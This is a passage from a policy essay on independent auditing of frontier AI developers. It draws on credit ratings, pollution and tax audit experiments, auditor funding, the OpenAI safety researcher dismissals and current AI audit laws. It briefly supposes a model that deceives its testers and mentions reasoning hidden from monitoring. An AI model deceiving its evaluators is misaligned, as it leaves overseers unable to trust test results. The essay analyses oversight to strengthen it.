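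Nuclear power has this problem too. In the United States, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and reactor operators together cover losses up to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle larger losses.

Supporters of AI insurance can reply that many precautions reduce both small and large risks. Better security for a model's weights, for example, makes both ordinary theft and theft by terrorists less likely. This reply is weaker for a model that deceives its testers, since it might cause no insurance claims before it caused a disaster. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also warn that insurance depends on strong liability laws, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against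 it. Insurers could usefully check a developer's ordinary precautions, but a government shouldn't rely on insurers to audit the worst risks.

### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to get copies of ratings without paying for them. Investors who commission AI audits might have the same problem, since each would prefer to let another investor pay.

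Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings first, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the period between the two changes as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Small judgments in the client's favor would have been enough to cause this, without either agency lying.

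The consequences became much worse when banks began packaging home loans into complicated securities. A few banks supplied much of the rating agencies' business and could take it to whichever agency gave the best rating. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

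Many regulations allowed certain funds and banks to treat highly rated securities more favorably, so issuers needed a high rating even if nobody believed it. A rule that let an AI developer raise money only after passing an audit would create the same demand for a passing result, and developers would look for the easiest auditor. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign credit rating agencies to rate complicated securities. The SEC completed the study but never adopted the system.

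### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a similar reform on pollution auditors in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. The state required many plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept the old system.

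For the plants under the new system, the researchers made four changes over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterward.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

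To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers also had technicians take measurements at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The technicians found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, which suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the auditors' characters. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat later made random assignment part of its regular audit system.

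The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each one. A government that copied only the central pool, and still let companies choose their auditors, might get a much smaller benefit.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors slant their reports to please whoever hires them, and that better terms can largely stop this. This probably applies to AI, because AI auditors also want repeat business. But some parts of an AI audit are harder to repeat. In Gujarat, a technician could hold a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI regulator could similarly rerun a test on a saved checkpoint or draw a new sample of access logs, but it would find it harder to re-check an opinion that a developer's safety argument is convincing, because two honest experts might disagree.

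Random assignment would also be less effective with few auditors. If only three organizations could examine a frontier model, and one had a conflict of interest, the developer would have an even chance of guessing its auditor. The regulator could instead assign individual specialists from several organizations to each audit team, which would make the auditors harder to predict and reduce the power of any one organization.

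A second experiment with many of the same Gujarat plants suggests that honest information is not enough. The researchers arranged for the regulator to inspect a random group of plants about twice as often as usual. The extra inspections did little to reduce pollution, apparently because the regulator mostly punished extreme offenders, which it was already good at finding.

### Four ways to pay

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay its auditor directly. This needs no new institution and charges each company for the work it causes, but it makes the auditor more dependent on its client than any other arrangement would. Anthropic has chosen to pay Accenture this way. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is placing staff inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and judge whether its models act in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said that it would pay directly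 because the work was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that one client's fees probably matter little to it, but it has another interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and help clients adopt it. Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron.

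Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum standards for assessors, and move them to a different company after a fixed period. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, provide the initial money. If contributions remained voluntary, a developer that disliked an audit could stop paying.

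A levy is a compulsory fee set by law, like the one that finances most of the PCAOB, so developers could not end it by withdrawing from a fund. It would work best if the regulator based it on spending and set it years in advance, so that neither developers nor politicians could easily cut it after a harsh report.

Taxpayers could pay instead, which would keep the industry's money out of the process. But they would then bear a cost that a few very rich companies create, and a government can quickly shrink its own audit staff, as happened at the IRS. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

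The regulator should choose the auditor, whoever provides the money. A levy would not remove the conflict of interest if each developer could still decide which auditor received its share.

### Money is easier to find than people

METR's donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, CNBC reports. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It placed six people at Anthropic, and teams of that size at five developers would take 30 people, well over half of its staff. METR also has model tests and other research to do.

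The other organizations are small too, and their first assignments are short. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Vals AI, which designs tests of AI models, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August, CNBC reports. However, testing models is only part of an audit.

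A government agency would need more people than any of these. If a regulator assigned 30 staff to each of five developers and employed another 50 for legal work, security and supervising private auditors, it would have 200 staff. At $500,000 each, including computing and overhead, they would cost $100 million a year. Five developers paying the contributions that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would provide between $50 million and $250 million, so the regulator might well have the money for these staff before it could recruit them.

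Developers can also hire evaluators away or buy the organizations they work for. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators who once worked for a developer may still own shares they can't yet sell, and that others may hope for a job there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the rules for its assessors. A law could set the same rules for everyone and bar a developer from buying its auditor for several years.

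### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The dismissals followed a suspected leak. In September, a news site reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving model design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's security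 staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with him to disappear.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A company spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for firing them. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns and says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations on keeping models open to monitoring.

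The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak says managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He also says OpenAI had authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

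Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still access from earlier work. She had asked the company to remove the access nearly a year before, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

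Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations it alleges, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, and messages that have disappeared can't support either side. A company may reasonably punish someone who leaks its secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to avoid auditors. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

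Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November, Constantin reports.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced on 16 November. The terms still give the company considerable control over conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally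 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

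An audit law could protect both the developer's secrets and employees who act as witnesses by creating a secure channel to the auditor that the developer can't read. Employees could use it without permission, and the auditor would face penalties for leaking what it learned. The developer could still punish an employee who sent secrets elsewhere. If the developer dismissed someone who had recently spoken to the auditor, it would have to give the regulator written reasons and evidence within a few days.

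## Setting the standard, the timetable and the penalties

An independent auditor with good access and willing witnesses still needs a standard to measure the company against. A regulator could ask whether the developer kept its own promises, whether it met a public rule, or whether the risk from its models is acceptably low. The same evidence can justify a clean opinion on one of these questions and an adverse opinion on another.

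### Three possible standards

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test each model for hacking ability before release and to "apply appropriate safeguards". Its staff test a new model, find that it can break into poorly defended networks, add a filter that blocks requests to do so, and release the model. The table shows what a clean opinion would mean under each standard.

| Standard | What a clean opinion would mean | What could still be wrong |
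|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety framework | Staff ran the promised test before release and added a safeguard | The promise was too weak, or the filter is easy to get past |
| A public rule, such as blocking 99 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests | The filter passed the required test | Attackers may use requests that the test leaves out |
| An acceptable level of risk, such as less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year | The auditor judged the risk to be below the limit | The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten |

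An auditor can use the developer's own framework immediately, but a developer can pass easily by promising little or by using untestable words like "appropriate". *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a business choosing its own accounting rules. It also criticizes OpenAI's 2023 framework, which let the company add protections to a dangerous model until it could argue that the model fell below a threshold OpenAI had set itself. Adding protections is sensible, but the company also decided when it had added enough. A law could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for every framework and requiring the auditor to list all changes since the last audit.

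A public rule applies the same test to every developer, so investors can compare the results. However, fixed rules soon become outdated. Within about a year of releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the underlying model, let it read images and connected it to an image generator. Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit standard written for the original product would have been useless by the end of 2023. A numerical limit also encourages companies to spend just enough to stay within it. If the test questions become public, they can end up in the training data, so the model is trained on the same questions used to test it.

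The public cares most about the level of risk, and some industries regulate it directly. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure with records of how often individual parts fail, but AI developers have no similar records for catastrophes. By the rule used earlier for clean invoices, showing from experience alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 company-years without a disaster, or 600 years for five developers. The auditor would have to judge the developer's argument instead, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6.

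A regulator should probably base a pass-or-fail audit on public minimum rules and the developer's own promises, since a court can review whether a test took place. The auditor could give a separate opinion on the level of risk, with no pass mark. Investors would see both, and would be less likely to assume that a company's models are safe because it follows its procedures.

### A board to keep the standard current

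Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more standards does harm, because companies face a growing number of inconsistent requirements and nobody is responsible for withdrawing obsolete ones. They propose a permanent audit standards board that would include developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public, among them people harmed by AI systems.

The board would revise audit methods as the technology changed, answer questions about new cases, and set up working groups for particular uses such as medicine. It would rely mainly on principles, backed by some minimum rules. A principle might require a developer to be open about its safeguards at each stage of a release. A rule requiring one particular test would be easier to check, but companies might run that test and do nothing more. The board's guidance would be law only if regulators adopted it. A government would still need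 a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

The proposal correctly treats standard-setting as a permanent job, but a board can be slow. The American accounting standards board, one of the models that Manheim and colleagues cite, worked on its current rule on leases from 2006 to 2016. An AI board would need a quicker procedure, such as the power to issue temporary standards within weeks, which would expire unless the full board confirmed them. Manheim and colleagues also concede that a board would not by itself stop the industry from capturing its regulators.

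### Before release, every year or continuously

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how quickly an annual audit of a model would go out of date. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, followed by Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and then Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An auditor who reported on Opus 4.6 in February and returned a year later would have missed at least four successors. Opus 5 came out in July, so a report on it would have described the newest Opus model for only about two months.

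An audit before each release would avoid this problem, and the developer would have a strong reason to cooperate because it wants to start selling. But the wish to sell also puts pressure on the auditor to finish quickly, and the developer may already be using the model internally. Manheim and colleagues suggest examining some checkpoints during training, since new abilities can appear suddenly. They also want auditors to test models before the developer has trained them to refuse harmful requests, at least if customers will be able to fine-tune the model.

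Continuous auditing catches changes between releases, but it costs the most, and auditors who work alongside the same company's staff for years may begin to share their views. Partly for this reason, American bank regulators move the lead examiners of large banks to other posts every few years.

An audit of the company's controls stays useful for longer than an audit of a model. Software companies already buy two kinds of report on their controls under an American accounting standard called SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular day, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report for February to September on a rule that Anthropic staff must test models before using them would have covered all five Opus models. The auditor could have checked whether staff obeyed the rule for each new model.

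Controls eventually go out of date. A company can rewrite a rule, lose the people who enforced it, or keep using a test that has become too easy to be informative. A reasonable compromise would probably be a yearly audit of controls, with a shorter test of each major new model before its first internal use. Each audit opinion should name the models it covers and give an expiry date.

### Who reads the report

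The regulator needs the full report, including any security weaknesses. The company's board needs it too, because directors can order repairs or replace a manager. They should get it directly from the auditor so that executives can't soften it first. Investors need to know the conclusion, the standard used, the models covered, any serious failures, and what the auditor could not examine. The public can have most of the same information, without details that would help an attacker.

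Manheim and colleagues also want the confidentiality agreement between the auditor and the company to be public, so that readers know what the auditor is not allowed to tell them. The auditor should send the report to the regulator and the company at the same time. If the company receives it first and decides whether to pass it on, the regulator may never see a bad report.

### When breaking the rules pays

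A developer might accept a bad report if breaking the rules earned it enough money. Let *G* be its gain from a violation, such as the extra sales from skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. Let *p* be the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects the violation, and *F* the penalty. The developer can expect to pay *p* × *d* × *F* on average, so its expected profit from the violation is:

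*G* − (*p* × *d* × *F*)

The violation does not pay if *p* × *d* × *F* is greater than *G*. Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* gives the size of penalty needed. Take a hypothetical developer that would gain $500 million, faces a 50 percent chance of an audit, and would have a 60 percent chance of being caught if audited:

*F* > $500 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.6) ≈ $1.67 billion

The penalty has to be more than three times the gain because the developer would escape it 70 percent of the time. If the regulator audited the company every time, a penalty of about $833 million would be enough. If the developer hid the evidence so that an audit had only a 20 percent chance of finding it, the penalty at the original audit rate would have to exceed $5 billion. These figures assume that the developer keeps its gain even when caught. If the regulator also took the gain away, a further penalty of about $1.17 billion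 would be enough in the first example.

Several AI laws cap fines far below these amounts. However, a start-up may be unable to pay a very large fine, and officials may hesitate to impose one. Shareholders also bear the cost of a company's fine, even though managers made the decision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act deals with this by punishing individual executives, who can face up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false financial report. An AI law could similarly punish managers who knowingly sign false statements about safety tests. Another possible penalty is withholding a company's permission to raise money.

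A regulator can also offer a lower penalty to companies that report their own violations. Suppose the full penalty in the example is $2 billion. A developer that stays silent expects to pay 0.5 × 0.6 × $2 billion, or $600 million, so it would save money by reporting itself if the reduced penalty were below $600 million. But the reduced penalty must also exceed the $500 million gain, or the developer could profit by breaking the rule and then reporting itself. For an accidental violation that earned the company nothing, the regulator could safely charge much less.

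### The Danish tax experiment

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but a regulator can raise it by getting records from someone other than the company. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested how much such records matter for income tax, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

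As in the American estimates, the audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. People who had been audited or received a letter then changed how much self-reported income they declared. Neither the audits nor the letters affected income that third parties reported, presumably because there was almost no cheating to deter.

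The experiment suggests that an AI regulator should first require cloud providers, chip suppliers and large customers to keep relevant records and share them with auditors. It could then concentrate its auditors on claims that no outsider can confirm, such as whether staff took a warning seriously. If outside records raised *d* from 0.6 to 0.95 in the earlier example, the penalty needed would fall from $1.67 billion to about $1.05 billion. If the records could also be matched by computer every time, as tax authorities do with wages, *p* would be 1 and the penalty could fall to about $530 million.

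However, a Danish employer usually gains little by helping a worker cheat, while some cloud providers own large stakes in the AI developers that rent their machines. These providers might be less willing to report a violation if doing so would reduce the value of their investment. An AI regulator would need to penalize providers for false records too.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of some commercial software since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell job applicants about the tools.

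The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

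Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the first months of the law in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether they do. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply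 to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. *Null Compliance* explains that this could be rational because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year by its calculation, while a published report showing bias could help applicants or federal officials bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

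The audits also had weaknesses. Employers may pool their data with that of other employers using the same tool and leave out very small groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) finds that a clean result may hide a violation because demographic data is missing and the pooling is unclear.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforced the city's AI hiring law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent never reached the department. The operator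 told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The deterrence formula shows how weak this enforcement was. If all 17 problems were real violations, the department detected about 6 percent of them. Even if it had examined every employer, the expected fine for a violation that lasted all year would have been about 6 percent of $547,500, or $32,000. An employer that saved more than that by ignoring the law would have profited. The maximum fine could be higher, because the law doesn't make clear whether the city can count a separate violation for each applicant or job advertisement.

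The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed. Even without special powers, the department should be able to read reports on public websites.

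A law for frontier developers could avoid most of these failures. The regulator could publish a list of the companies the law covers, which is much easier for a handful of developers than for all of a city's employers. Auditors could file every report in a central register, including reports on tools or models that a company later withdrew.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids null compliance by having the European Commission, the EU's executive body, name the companies covered. The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and each must pay for an independent audit every year.

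The auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It sends the reports to the authorities and later publishes them with confidential parts removed. The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor can't take a fee that depends on the result and can't have sold the company related services in the previous year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue.

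The first reports, which companies published in late 2024, gave outsiders far more detail about compliance than New York's single table of ratios. But the act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risk without defining these words precisely, and the audit rules require each company to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can therefore end up partly checking the company against its own standard instead of a public rule. Some auditors also declined to give conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones readers most wanted to know about.

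The Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering the social network X to pay €120 million for deceptive verification marks and transparency failures. It had opened its investigation two years earlier and announced its preliminary findings before companies published any of the yearly audits. The fine is therefore evidence for a regulator's own investigations rather than for the audits, although the audits may still have led companies to fix problems quietly.

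### The danger of false comfort

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people trust an audited company more and watch it less closely. Manheim and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which an audit improves a company's reputation without making its products safer. Two cases suggest that this danger is real. New York's bias reports showed almost no problems, and Moody's gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities.

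How much an audit should reassure investors depends on how many weaknesses it detects. If 20 of 100 companies have a serious hidden weakness, and auditors detect 60 percent of these weaknesses and never fail a sound company, 12 companies fail the audit and 88 receive clean opinions. Eight of those 88, or about 9 percent, still have a serious weakness. If auditors detect 90 percent, the share falls to about 2 percent. But if they detect only 6 percent, as New York's department may have done, the share is about 19 percent, barely below the 20 percent before the audit. Investors who stopped making their own checks because of such an audit would probably be worse off.

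This objection is a good reason to reject weak audits, but not audits in general. Without an audit, investors and the public would have to rely mostly on the developer's own claims, which can also give false comfort. The regulator can help them judge an audit by stating its assurance level and publishing auditors' deficiency rates, as the PCAOB does.

Auditors also need to be able to report failure. Financial auditors usually let a company correct its figures before they report, but Manheim and colleagues want AI auditors to report serious safety failures even if the developer fixes them during the audit, because a company that built one unsafe system may have built others. They would also treat it as a warning sign if a developer's own staff had never caught a failure before the auditors arrived.

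A developer that has to reveal its faults might look less hard for them. The auditor could reduce this incentive by keeping two lists, one of faults the developer found and reported, and one of faults it missed or concealed. Investors could then see that a developer with ten faults on the first list and none on the second may be safer than one with none on the first and three on the second.

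## How existing and proposed audit rules compare

As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to undergo outside safety audits, which begin in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish their safety practices but not to hire an auditor. California will also register and approve auditors, but developers won't have to use them. The EU has no yearly audit of AI models, but its officials can demand documents, test models and impose fines. The White House accord consists of promises. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the most demanding audits but override most of the state rules.

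### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit it requires as a significant step beyond the earlier laws in California and New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

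SB 315 closely follows California's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty therefore applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish, implement and annually update a safety framework that covers matters such as cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of internal deployment.

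Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

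The developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the developer complied with the law. The law also has rules on the auditor's access, the report, record-keeping and publication, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Because the developer's central duty is to write and follow a framework, the auditor will probably spend most of the time checking whether the company kept its own promises. The law requires the framework to address certain subjects, including internal deployment, but the developer's promises on each subject can still be weak.

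Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement suggests that large developers can accept a yearly audit. It may also help explain why the law lets them set so much of the standard.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in each new model's report how involved outside evaluators were. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. SB 53 does not require an audit, unlike SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required yearly audits and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed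 in 2024.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in poor rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence and lets officials check their claims. The report finds that California still needs a stronger supply of evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. Without an audit duty, officials depend heavily on company disclosures and whistleblowers.

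In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits in the state to register first. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

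SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier for state-approved independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs must show that they can assess AI risks, and must report each year on their methods and any funding that could affect their independence. Developers that use them get a modest benefit. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, according to Mondaq. It is hard to estimate how much this helps developers until a court has applied the rule.

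Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September, brought some of these deadlines forward, and the state must publish its criteria for approving IVOs by 1 May 2027. The order also called for recommendations, developed with national experts and due by 16 November, on four stronger measures:

- placing IVOs inside frontier developers
- having IVOs verify safety frameworks and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify
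- wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model

The first two measures would bring California close to an audit regime. The order called for an assessment of whether such measures were feasible and effective, but imposed none of them on developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the act, like SB 53, has no audit duty. But the department already examines banks and insurers, so New York may be well placed to add an audit duty.

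### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies on officials instead of hired auditors. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

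Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office's formal requests of 24 August about security appear to fall under this article. If the documents are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can ask for access to the model through its ordinary interface or for deeper access, including to source code.

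Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access. It can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

Developers may sign a separate Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. The code suggests that a public call open for 20 business days could count as such a search. The second exception is easy to meet while there are so few evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

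The European AI Office has stronger powers than any in Illinois, including deeper access and much larger fines. However, it does not have to use them on a schedule or give an opinion on each developer, so an investor checking in a given month whether a company had passed would often find no European report.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It contains the safety rules from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they had released on 4 June. They split the draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

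The June draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill instead has three tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
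|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

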